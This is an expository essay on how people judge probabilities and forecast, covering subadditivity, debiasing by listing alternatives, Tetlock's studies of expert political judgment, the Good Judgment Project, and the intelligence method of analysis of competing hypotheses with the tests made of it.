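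When people judge the parts of a possibility separately, their probabilities often add up to more than the probability they give the whole, which psychologists call subadditivity. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students gave an average estimate of 58% for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States was due to natural causes. The average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

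Tversky and Koehler found that when there are only two possibilities, the probabilities people assign them add up to 100%. With more than two, the total is too high, because people judge each possibility against a vague "everything else" and give that alternative too little support. The excess is smaller when people estimate frequencies, which also reduces errors in the Linda problem, and larger when the evidence is compatible with several of the possibilities. Evidence that fits every possibility equally well should not change their probabilities, but people tend to raise all of them.

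Some of the increase may be justified if the question mentions a cause that people had overlooked, as with the forecasters who read about Poland. But the students are unlikely to have overlooked cancer as a cause of death.

### Thinking of reasons against

Listing rival explanations seems an obvious remedy for overlooking them, and several experiments support it. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, gave 73 people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For ten questions, people chose an answer and gave the probability that it was right. On average they were 72% confident and got 63% right. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer. Their average confidence was 70% and they got 67% right, so the gap between confidence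 and accuracy shrank from 9 points to 3.

In a second experiment, 200 people chose answers before writing down reasons for or against them. Writing one reason for the chosen answer barely changed the gap between confidence and accuracy, which was 9.8 points without the reason and 9.4 with it. Koriat and colleagues concluded that finding a supporting reason is roughly what people do anyway. Writing one reason against the chosen answer cut the gap from 7.4 points to 5.2 and improved people's calibration, the agreement between their stated probabilities and how often they were right. Writing one reason of each kind helped only slightly, and that improvement could have been due to chance.

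Arguing against their own answers was the useful task, and people found it the hardest. Koriat and colleagues had to exclude 11 of the 66 people assigned to it because they had written only or mostly arguments in favor. In the first experiment, people's confidence rose with the strength of the reasons they wrote for their answer, but those who wrote strong reasons against it were no less confident than those who wrote weak ones.

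In the experiments on explanation, people became more confident in an outcome after explaining it. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, asked some participants to explain a second outcome as well, which brought their estimates back down. The second outcome didn't have to be the opposite of the first. In one study, people explained a win by a football team, and some then explained a different version of the same result, such as a convincing win instead of a narrow one, which also reduced the bias.

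Explaining two wins by the same team left people less sure of that team, which should not have happened if they had just averaged the two outcomes they explained. Hirt and Markman concluded that finding one alternative makes people realize the result is less predictable than they thought, and that they then think of more alternatives on their own.

An alternative has to be plausible to lower people's confidence in their favorite story. In Hirt and Markman's third study, people explained how the favorite would win a championship, and then how another team would. Explaining a win by a serious contender lowered their estimates for the favorite, but explaining a win by a hopeless team didn't. In six other experiments, on trivia questions and chance events, adding implausible alternatives often made people more confident in the main one, apparently because it looked stronger beside them. The effect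 appeared in people's bets and verbal ratings, but not in their numerical estimates. An analyst who lists only implausible rivals to her favorite story may therefore end up believing it more.

### Does asking for many alternatives backfire?

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) reports that listing ten alternatives shook a belief less than listing two. Its experiments concern hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. In the first, 56 students read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Students who weren't told who had won gave the side they were judging a 55% chance on average. The others read that one side had won, listed either 2 or 10 thoughts about how the other side could have won, and then estimated the chance that it would have. The average estimate was 45% among students who had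 to list 2 thoughts and 24% among those who had to list 10.

In the second experiment, 79 students estimated how likely they would have thought the reported outcome if they hadn't known it. Students who didn't know the outcome gave it 48%, and those who knew it and listed nothing gave it 58%. Those who knew it and listed 2 thoughts about the other side winning gave it 54%, which was not reliably different from listing nothing. Those who listed 10 gave it 68%.

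Sanna and colleagues attributed this to how hard the task felt. On a scale from 1 to 7, the median difficulty rating was 3 for listing two thoughts and 6 for listing ten. Students who struggled to find ten ways for the war to end differently seem to have inferred that there weren't many. In a follow-up study, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, Sanna and Schwarz found that the backfire disappeared when people blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

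Failing to find rivals after a serious search is some evidence that there are few, as Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger argued. But the students in the second experiment who had to list ten thoughts listed almost nine on average. They found the task hard because of the quota, and thinking of that many ways for the other side to win should have made its victory seem more possible.

There are good reasons to doubt these results. Lawrence Sanna resigned from the University of Michigan in 2012 after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn found patterns in his data that looked too good to be true. Journals have retracted at least eight of his papers, including one about how easily thoughts come to mind (Retraction Watch, *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna*). The 2002 paper is not among those eight, but the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack found that nine effects from Sanna's papers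 on this subject, including those from the war experiments, were all far larger than other researchers usually get (Replicability-Index, *Aber bitte ohne Sanna*, 2021). Norbert Schwarz, Sanna's co-author, replied that the size of such effects depends on the topic and the people, and that he had no reason to think the pattern wouldn't appear again. He also said he was not present when the experiments were run.

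The theory behind the backfire comes from a 1991 study by Schwarz and others, in which people rated themselves as less assertive after recalling 12 examples of their own assertive behavior than after recalling 6. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) combined 263 studies of this kind and found a medium-sized effect, but estimated that selective publication had inflated it by up to a third. Larger attempts to repeat the original study have failed. It was the only one of 12 experiments that did not replicate in a large national sample, according to Replicability-Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021). Groncki, Beaudry and Sauer repeated it with 661 people and found no effect on how assertive people thought they were. Ingendahl, Höhs and Pulm (2025), in *Ease of Retrieval in Evaluative Conditioning*, tested whether the effect extends to things people learn to like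 or dislike because they appear alongside something pleasant or unpleasant. Asking people to recall many of those pairings instead of a few made the task harder but didn't change what they liked.

One study that Sanna did not work on supports part of the idea. In *Activating a mental simulation mind-set through generation of alternatives*, Hirt, Kardes and Markman (2004) had students explain why the Portland Trail Blazers would win their basketball division, which raised the students' estimates of the team's chances. Some of the students then had to name either two (easy) or eight (hard) other contenders for a football title or for best TV sitcom. Naming two reduced the bias toward Portland, even when the contenders were sitcoms, but only among people who scored low on a measure of how much they need order and predictability.

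Listing a few plausible rival explanations probably helps, and it isn't clear that asking for many does harm. A forecaster who struggles to think of a fifth should still keep the first four.

### Tetlock's scenario exercises

Thinking about alternatives can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to difficulty. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who spent two decades collecting forecasts from political experts, tested the exercises that scenario consultants sell as a cure for overconfidence and reported the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. A 2006 post on Econlib, an economics website, describes how he had experts imagine a range of futures for Canada, including its possible breakup, and for the Japanese economy.

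Before the exercise, the probabilities the experts gave to the different outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterward, every outcome seemed more likely to them, and for Canada the total averaged 158%. In Tetlock's account, an expert starts with the abstract possibility that Canada falls apart and then imagines how, with Quebec seceding, the Maritime provinces clinging to Ontario, and Alberta considering joining the United States. The more of these vivid, believable stories she explores, the harder she finds it to remember what else could happen. Support theory would predict this, since the exercise spells out one possibility after another.

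Only one of the outcomes could happen, so probabilities that add up to 158% can't be right. Suppose that for each outcome, an expert bought a ticket that paid $100 if it happened, at the price that was fair according to her own probabilities. She would spend $158 and get back $100, whatever happened to Canada.

The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen, but this is weaker evidence against the exercise than the total. Canada stayed together, but Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, so a high estimate for a break-up was not obviously foolish. In *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review of the book, LeCompte writes that there is limited evidence that the exercises made forecasts less accurate.

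LeCompte reports that imagining a scenario raised experts' estimates of its probability more than those of people outside the field. The effect was also larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stayed the same, and for more detailed scenarios. In Tetlock's study, the foxes, experts who combine many partial theories, inflated their estimates more than the hedgehogs, who reason from one big theory. Foxes who specialized in the country in question inflated theirs the most. The foxes were better forecasters in the rest of the study, but here they were willing to take an odd story seriously, while the hedgehogs dismissed it. The specialists presumably knew enough to fill in the details.

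This seems to contradict Koriat and colleagues, who found that thinking about the other side made people better calibrated. The number of possibilities may explain the difference. Koriat's questions had two answers, so giving one 70% meant giving the other 30%. Tetlock's experts judged several futures and could raise the probability of one without lowering another's. Tetlock also found that when experts imagined how past events might have gone differently, they remembered their own forecasts more accurately, though still not perfectly. But the probabilities they gave to these alternative histories again added up to far more than 100%.

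### Sharing one total

An expert who notices that her probabilities total more than 100% can correct them in more than one way. Suppose she gave a united Canada 75% and a break-up 25% before the exercise. Afterward she gives a united Canada 70% and four detailed ways of breaking up 25%, 20%, 15% and 10%, for a total of 140%. She could divide each number by 1.4 to bring the total to 100%, but that would leave a united Canada and a break-up at 50% each. The probability of a break-up would double because she had split it into four scenarios while treating unity as one.

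According to LeCompte, when Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes tended to keep the proportions from the exercise. In this example the hedgehog would go back to 25%, losing anything useful she had learned, and the fox would end up near 50%, which preserves the bias.

She can avoid both by first dividing 100% among the main outcomes, then dividing each outcome's share among the ways it could happen. The four routes to a break-up have to share its original 25%, unless one of them is a cause she had overlooked. In that case she can raise the 25%, but the extra points have to come from a united Canada or from the catch-all. She should also list how Canada could stay together, such as a deal between Quebec and the federal government, or voters fearing the economic cost of leaving. If she raises a break-up to 40% with no catch-all,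 she has to give unity 60%, and if that looks too low to her, she doesn't believe the 40%.

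## Tetlock's evidence on forecasters who rely on one big theory

The Canada exercise was part of the much larger study Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment*. He wanted to know whether people who explain politics for a living can also predict it. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he was 30 and by far the most junior member of a committee where renowned experts discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. Many of their confident predictions contradicted one another, and counterarguments had no effect.

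### The experts and their forecasts

Between 1984 and 2003, Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts. In *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he says they included government officials, professors and journalists, with views ranging from Marxist to libertarian. Most had a doctorate, and they averaged about 12 years' experience in their field. They forecast, for example, whether apartheid would end peacefully and whether the dot-com bubble would burst. They answered questions both inside and outside their specialties.

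Accounts of the study give different sizes, probably because they count different things. Tetlock gives 28,000 predictions, while *the dismal performance* (2010) gives 82,361. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* also gives the larger figure but calls them "probability estimates". A typical question had three possible outcomes, and the expert gave a probability for each, so 82,361 estimates would make about 27,450 predictions, which is close to Tetlock's figure.

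Collins describes the forecasting questions in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. An expert might have to predict whether a government would lose ground, hold its position or grow stronger at the next election, or whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. The expert rated each outcome from 0 to 10, and the ratings had to add up to 10, so 6, 3 and 1 meant 60%, 30% and 10%.

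Tetlock scored the answers for calibration and for discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. In an invented example, governments survive 60 of 100 elections. A forecaster who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which governments will survive. Another gives 90% to 60 governments, of which 54 survive, and 15% to the other 40, of which 6 survive. She is just as well calibrated, and she discriminates well.

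### How the experts did

Tetlock compared the experts with several benchmarks, including a "dart-throwing chimp" that gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. The experts barely beat the chimp. They clearly beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but did worse than simple rules that predicted more of the same and much worse than statistical models. They did about as well outside their own fields as inside them.

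The economist Bryan Caplan thinks this treats the experts too harshly. The questions were hard, and the list of answers left out absurd options. If growth of a million percent had been one of the options, any expert would have ruled it out, while the chimp would have given it a one-in-three chance. Collins grants the point but thinks the simple rules are a fairer benchmark than the chimp, and the experts still did poorly against those rules. The experts may also have answered many questions off the top of their heads, since nothing was at stake.

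The experts' style of thinking made a difference to their accuracy, but their years of experience and political ideology did not. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between hedgehog and fox. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, say that the foxes beat random guessing and sometimes the simple rules, though not by much, while the hedgehogs did clearly worse than random guessing. Hedgehogs were far more likely to call an outcome certain or impossible. They also tended to say "moreover" when explaining a forecast, while foxes tended to say "however".

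Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-term forecasts in their own fields. Tetlock also found that the experts with the biggest media profiles tended to forecast less accurately than their less famous colleagues. Journalists may prefer confident experts with clear stories, and if so, the public hears disproportionately from people who forecast badly.

The average expert in Tetlock's study did slightly better than a dart-throwing chimp, though the study is often summed up as showing that experts did no better. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues reject this summary in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* and say that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did. Gardner and Tetlock's own essay may have contributed to the exaggeration by describing the experts as "only a bit better than the proverbial dart-throwing chimpanzee".

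### How one theory comes to explain everything

For example, a hedgehog might think that economic interest drives all politics. If someone asks her whether a region will vote for independence, and leaving would cost the voters money, she can immediately use her theory to tell a story in which they stay.

If she then reads that unemployment is rising, she reasons that frightened voters won't take risks, and if she reads that it is falling, that voters have more to lose. Either report would fit her story, so neither is evidence for it, but she adds whichever one she reads as another reason, with a "moreover," and ends up nearly certain.

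If the region votes to leave, the forecaster can say that the voters must have come to expect more money from independence. Her theory would have explained either result, so she sees no reason to doubt it and applies it unchanged to the next question.

Her probabilities will also be off if she forgets that her theory may be wrong. Suppose she is 70% sure of the theory, and the region has a 90% chance of staying if it is right but only a 20% chance if it is wrong. The chance that the region stays is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2, or 69%, but she will say 90%. According to Collins, Tetlock found that his experts, foxes included, almost always worked out the odds as if their own view of the world were correct.

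People with opposite theories can tell causal stories that fit the same facts. *Judging Judgment* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2010) describes how liberals and conservatives interpreted the buildup of nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Liberals predicted that the arms race would run out of control without treaties, while conservatives predicted that strong weapons and alliances would keep the peace. *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs* (Tetlock, 2007), a summary of a talk, describes how both camps misjudged the Soviet Union of the 1980s and then explained their mistakes away. Tetlock called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure", a situation in which people learn nothing whatever the outcome.

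A fox has several partial theories, and they often conflict. She might think that money matters to voters, that national pride does too, and that polls taken a month before a referendum are usually close to the result. These theories push her estimate in different directions, and averaging them keeps it away from the extremes.

This account fits the results, but the study can't prove it because Tetlock didn't assign people at random to think like hedgehogs. The hedgehogs may have forecast badly for some other reason, such as a confident temperament that also draws people to big theories.

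### How far the experts changed their minds

Tetlock's test of how experts updated their beliefs bears more directly on the mechanism. He used the odds each expert had put on the possible outcomes beforehand to calculate how far their beliefs should have shifted, and compared this with how far they did shift. When a result surprised them, foxes moved about 59% of the distance that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs about 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs moved the wrong way and became more confident in a theory that had just failed.

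For example, an expert might be 75% sure of a theory that gives a government a 20% chance of falling this year. If the theory is wrong, the chance is 60%. If the government falls, Bayes' rule lowers her confidence to 50%, because 0.75 × 0.2 equals 0.25 × 0.6. At the average rates of updating, a fox's confidence would drop to about 60% and a hedgehog's to about 70%.

Many experts remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had, which left them less reason to revise their views. Hedgehogs did this more than foxes.

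### What experts said after a miss

After a failed forecast, experts had a small stock of defenses. Tetlock heard the same ones in the debate over the Iraq War:

- It almost happened.
- It will still happen, and only the timing was wrong.
- It was the right mistake to make, because too much caution is better than too little.

The book's first chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (online at Barnes & Noble), gives examples from people who had supported the invasion of Iraq. Some said that the weapons of mass destruction would yet turn up, or that Saddam Hussein's party had moved them to Syria. Others conceded that they had overestimated his arsenal but thought it had been prudent to do so.

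Any of these defenses can be true. Quebec, for example, came within about a point of voting for independence. But experts who said that their own forecast had nearly come true almost never made the same allowance for a rival's. And if a forecaster gives no date, she can always say that only the timing was wrong, so her forecast can't be proved wrong.

Tetlock also tested the defenses by changing the scoring to give credit for near misses and for erring on the safe side, but the hedgehogs still trailed the foxes. Some hedgehogs replied that the questions looked only a few years ahead and that the long-run trends would prove them right. Collins repeats Tetlock's answer that the hedgehogs believed in many different trends and only a few of them could be right.

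### What speaks for the hedgehogs

Some hedgehogs foresaw events early that few others expected, including civil war in Yugoslavia, Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and the collapse of the internet bubble. Hedgehogs also predicted a global depression, nuclear attacks by developing countries and a Dow Jones index of 36,000, none of which had happened by the time of Tetlock's 2007 talk. Bold theorists seem more farsighted to someone who remembers only their hits, so judging how much a bold forecast is worth requires counting the misses too.

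Hedgehogs forecast much better as a group than individually. The average of their forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs and was about as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat about 70% of individual foxes. Hedgehogs with opposite theories make opposite mistakes, and averaging cancels many of them. So when a reader hears one big theory, it helps to look for people who hold the others and give each of them some weight.

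Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist who forecasts with game theory, has a different objection. He agrees that expert judgment predicts badly, but he thinks the hedgehog-like approach of using general laws that apply everywhere has barely had an equal chance, because Tetlock chose experts who knew many facts about a country or a subject, and few political scientists worked with such laws. He points to hundreds of forecasts that he and others published before the outcomes were known. In a 2006 comparison on European Union decisions, other models beat his, and he then built a new version that beat them on the same data.

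Unlike the theory in the independence example, a model takes in numbers and gives a forecast that its author can't adjust after the event without others noticing. This is presumably also part of why statistical models beat every group in Tetlock's study, although Gardner and Tetlock add that such models tend to work well until they fail.

### Can people learn to forecast better?

In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a four-year forecasting tournament. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers ran the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the tournament's first two years, in which volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether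 Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011.

Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to take one of two courses, each about 45 minutes long, or no course.

Probability training taught people to look for a reference class, a set of similar past cases that supplies a base rate. It also taught them to average estimates from polls, models and expert panels, to extend past trends where that made sense, and to watch for overconfidence. Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. It also warned them against predicting too much change and against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, as Tetlock's experts had done for Canada.

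The tournament used the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and what happened across the possible outcomes. A forecaster who gives an event 90% scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 2, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.5.

Mellers and colleagues give first-year error scores at three stages in the life of a question for people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and people in teams. A simple average of these scores is 0.36 without training, 0.34 with scenario training and 0.31 with probability training. Scenario training therefore cut the error by about 5% and probability training by about 13%. Both gains were statistically significant, and so was the difference between them. Tetlock and colleagues put the gain from training at 8% to 12%, citing a 2016 study by Chang and others.

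| First-year training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

The table gives the scores of people who worked alone. For them, scenario training made no difference in the middle of a question's life.

Imagining more possible futures improved forecasts a little, at least when people also learned to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Looking up how often similar events had happened helped more. We can't tell from this result which part of either course helped, because each taught several things at once.

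Both courses mattered less than selecting good forecasters. Mellers and colleagues put the best 2% of first-year forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into separate teams. In the last week before a question closed, these teams scored 0.07, against 0.16 for ordinary teams. They also updated more often, making an average of 7.8 forecasts per question, against 1.4 for people who worked alone. When ordinary forecasters gave a forecast of 100% soon after a question opened, it came true only about 70% of the time, which Mellers and colleagues attribute to a lack of updating.

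A good forecasting method can still do badly on a single question. In September 2011 the tournament's organizers asked forecasters whether government forces would be involved in a deadly confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started from the base rate, about 20% for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 1.31.

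The tournament's questions covered a narrow range. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes them as mostly about events between a month and a year ahead, worded so that a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Base rates work well for such questions. The tournament provides much less evidence about forecasting events that are unprecedented or decades away, where people rely on stories most.

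### What accurate forecasters write

Tetlock and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karvetski and others, which found that better forecasters gave more "dialectically complex" reasons for their answers, meaning that they set opposing arguments against each other and tried to reconcile them. This resembles the foxes' habit of saying "however", and it fits Koriat and colleagues' finding that people become better calibrated after writing a reason against their own answer. The study found only a correlation, though, so it doesn't show that giving reasons of this kind improves a forecast.

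One forecaster's 1997 account of nuclear proliferation is an example of a good explanation. The forecaster wrote that many states could build a nuclear bomb but powerful forces held them back. South Asia and North Korea were exceptions, in the forecaster's view, because nationalist feeling there was stronger than sanctions. The forecaster wrote that "India and Pakistan are on the edge of declaring" and that North Korea was five to ten years away. The Middle East was harder to predict, but Israel and the United States were watching. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006.

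Tetlock and colleagues picked this example after they knew the outcome, so its success alone proves little. But they also found, from the pattern of forecasts, that specialists generally seemed to reason this way and outsiders didn't. This causal story also had unusually many ways to fail, because it implied which countries would get the bomb, which probably wouldn't, and roughly when.

### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

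The 1997 explanation comes from a small side project. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked a few dozen people how likely it was that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecast period ended in 2022.

Specialists forecast the spread of nuclear weapons better than other well-educated forecasters did, with an average error of 0.034 against 0.057 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of getting nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. In forecasts 10 and 25 years ahead, specialists also beat a rule that used the true rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

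The specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes, with an average error of 0.097 against 0.092 for the others. Accuracy also fell 2.5 times as fast with longer forecast horizons. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that this is because scientists know much more about what it takes to build a bomb than about what makes a border move. If so, a causal story deserves more weight when someone has tested the causes in it.

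The evidence is limited because only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. To give forecasters a fair chance, Tetlock and colleagues chose things that change slowly. They also warn against sweeping conclusions.

In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years. Specialists put it at 11% and the others at 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. Had there been a nuclear war before 2007, they would have scored worse than everyone else. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a single run of history whether the yearly risk was 5% or almost nothing. Even with a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of getting through 25 years without a nuclear war is 28%, so the peaceful outcome is only about 3.6 times as probable if the risk was negligible as if it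 was 5%.

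## Analysis of competing hypotheses: the method and its tests

Many intelligence analysts learn a fixed procedure for weighing rival explanations, called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), whereas the forecasters Tetlock studied could weigh them however they liked. Richards Heuer of the US Central Intelligence Agency devised ACH for especially difficult problems and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of a 1999 book.

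Heuer thought most analysts begin with the answer they suspect is right and check whether the information supports it. If it does, they stop, and if it doesn't, they dismiss the information or try another answer in the same way. He called this satisficing, which means taking the first solution that seems good enough. Most of the evidence for a favorite answer usually fits other answers too, and an analyst who examines one answer at a time never finds this out.

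### The eight steps

In Heuer's example, analysts in 1993 wanted to know whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed the headquarters of the Iraqi intelligence service. He made up the evidence to show how the procedure works.

1. List the possible hypotheses, ideally in a group whose members think differently.
2. List the evidence and arguments for and against each one. Include assumptions, and anything that ought to be visible if a hypothesis were true but isn't.
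3. Draw a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence. Take one row at a time and mark whether the evidence is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Reword, add or merge hypotheses where necessary, and remove evidence that doesn't help to tell them apart.
5. Go down the columns, try to disprove each hypothesis, and rank them tentatively.
6. Ask how the conclusion would change if the few decisive pieces of evidence were false or deceptive.
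7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Name future events that would be a reason to change the conclusion.

In step 3, the analyst takes one piece of evidence at a time and compares it with every hypothesis, as she would to work out a likelihood ratio. Her instinct would be to take one hypothesis and gather everything that supports it. In the Iraqi example, a public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark in every column, because he might say one thing and do another. Heuer called evidence diagnostic if it helps to separate the hypotheses, as longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents do, because they are more likely if Iraq is planning to retaliate than if it isn't. A doctor can tell from a high temperature that a patient is ill, but it is little help in deciding which illness it is.

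Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so removing it in step 4 loses nothing. Keeping it would make the case for the favored hypothesis look stronger than it is. Heuer found that analysts who did this step often realized that their judgment depended on very few facts.

In step 5, analysts concentrate on the evidence against each hypothesis, and the one with the least against it is probably the most likely. Heuer reasoned that anyone can list plenty of evidence for almost any reasonable hypothesis, but a single fact that contradicts it may be enough to reject it. A similar argument applies to causal stories that are easy to tell. He called the count of marks against each hypothesis a rough ranking and said analysts must make the decision themselves.

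Heuer also warned against rejecting a hypothesis only because there is no evidence for it. If an enemy has planned a deception well, analysts shouldn't expect to see signs of it, so seeing none hardly counts against the hypothesis of deception.

### From marks to numbers

Heuer's matrix used plus and minus signs, and later versions of ACH use numbers. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tried one on invented police cases in which a graffiti suspect is either a gang member or a street artist. In their example, an analyst has filled in the matrix like this:

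| Evidence | Gang member | Street artist |
|---|---|---|
| A background check makes it "likely" that he is a street artist | −2 | 0 |
| An informant of unknown reliability calls him a street artist | −0.5 | 0 |
| A completely reliable informant calls him a gang member | 0 | −4 |
| Total | −2.5 | −4 |

A hypothesis loses points for evidence against it but gains none for evidence that supports it. It loses more points when the source is good and the evidence is relevant. The gang member has lost fewer points, so he is the more likely of the two.

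Bayes' rule gives the same ranking here. Suppose "likely" means 75%, the first informant is right 55% of the time, and the second is right 95% of the time. The chance that the suspect is a street artist starts at 75%, rises to 79% after the first informant, and falls to 16% after the second. But an analyst who had only the scores of −2.5 and −4 would know which hypothesis was ahead but not whether its chance was 84% or 55%.

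### Where the scoring goes wrong

In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) gave analysts a problem with an exact answer. Four tribes live in an invented region: the Acanda (5% of the population), the Bango (20%), the Conda (30%) and the Dengo (45%). Someone has captured a randomly chosen inhabitant and given him a truth serum, and the analysts must work out his tribe from twelve facts about him. One fact is that he is under 40, which is true of 10% of the Acanda and of the Bango, and 90% of the Conda and of the Dengo.

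To find the probability of each tribe, an analyst multiplies its share of the population by the chances that a member would match each of the twelve facts, assuming that the facts are independent within a tribe. The analyst then divides the result by the total for all four tribes. The chance that a Conda would match all twelve facts is about 8.5 in a million, and multiplying it by the tribe's population share of 0.30 gives about 2.6 in a million. The total for the four tribes is about 5.6 in a million, so the chance that he is a Conda is 46%.

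Now suppose she uses ACH instead. A fact that is true of only 10% of a tribe costs that tribe 2 points, a fact that is true of 25% costs 1 point, and anything more common costs nothing. (This scoring is an illustration, since ACH leaves analysts to decide where to draw the lines.)

| Tribe | Share of population | ACH score | Chance from the twelve facts alone | Chance with population shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
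| Acanda | 5% | −7 | 36% | 8% |
| Bango | 20% | −7 | 16% | 15% |
| Conda | 30% | −7 | 33% | 46% |
| Dengo | 45% | −7 | 15% | 31% |

All four tribes tie because each has two facts at 10% and three at 25%. The tribes differ only in how well the other seven facts fit them, and ACH discards that information.

The table also shows the effect of ignoring prior probabilities. On the twelve facts alone, the prisoner is most likely an Acanda, but so few people in the region are Acanda that the correct probability is 8%. None of the eight steps requires a base rate. An analyst could enter the size of the tribe as another row of evidence, but that would take only a point or two off the Acanda hypothesis's score, whereas the correct calculation multiplies its likelihood by 0.05.

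Moving her cutoffs slightly can change the ranking. If she also subtracts a point for facts that are true of 40% of a tribe, the Dengo drop to −9 and come last, although they are the second most likely tribe. Mandel and colleagues give a similar example. Three analysts agree on which evidence counts against two hypotheses and which evidence is stronger, but they reach three different rankings because they disagree about when to call evidence "very inconsistent".

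Mandel and colleagues think the rule of counting only the evidence against a hypothesis may come from a misreading of the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper argued that scientists can refute universal claims but never prove them. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but hardly any single report could refute "Iran is developing a nuclear weapon", so evidence for such a claim matters too. But under ACH, a hypothesis with four strong pieces of evidence for it and one strong piece against it ranks below one with almost no evidence for it and one weak piece against it.

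### Does ACH reduce confirmation bias?

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken intelligence on Iraq's weapons, a 2004 US law required intelligence agencies to use structured techniques. ACH is among the best known of these, but few people had tested it when the law passed. In 1999, Robert Folker found that it helped analysts with one problem but not another.

Heuer's main aim was to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, or to give it more weight. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) tested whether his method does this, using 24 employees of a research company, 12 of whom had worked as intelligence analysts. The researchers asked them what had caused an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa in 1989. A crew member might have rammed the bags of powder in too hard, friction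 might have caused a spark, or the gun captain might have planted a device to kill himself and others.

Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the three explanations after each round. Cheikes and colleagues chose the evidence so that the early rounds favored ramming and the gun captain, but friction had the least evidence against it by the end. Half the participants used ACH.

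After the last round, both groups still gave ramming the most points, an average of 36 with ACH and 43 without. Friction, the answer ACH should have led to, averaged 32 with ACH and 29 without. Participants also gave more weight to evidence for explanations they already favored. This was measured by the correlation between their confidence in an explanation and how strongly they thought the next round supported it. Among those who had never worked as analysts, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it. Among former analysts, it was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, a difference that could have been due to chance.

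The result for people without experience rests on 12 participants. The ACH group also rated each piece of evidence as they read it, while the others rated all of it at the end, so the matrix wasn't the only difference. Paul Lehner, one of the researchers, and his colleagues published the same study in a journal in 2008, and that article is often cited as a separate test. Karvetski and Mandel report that Martha Whitesmith found in 2019 that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence.

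Analysts may also need less protection from this bias than Heuer thought. When researchers gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets completed matrices, about two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% used only the evidence for it, and 15% used only the evidence against it, as ACH recommends. When the evidence became less credible, nearly all who weighed both sides changed their answer, as they should have. Only a third of those who used just the evidence against did so, though that group had only nine people.

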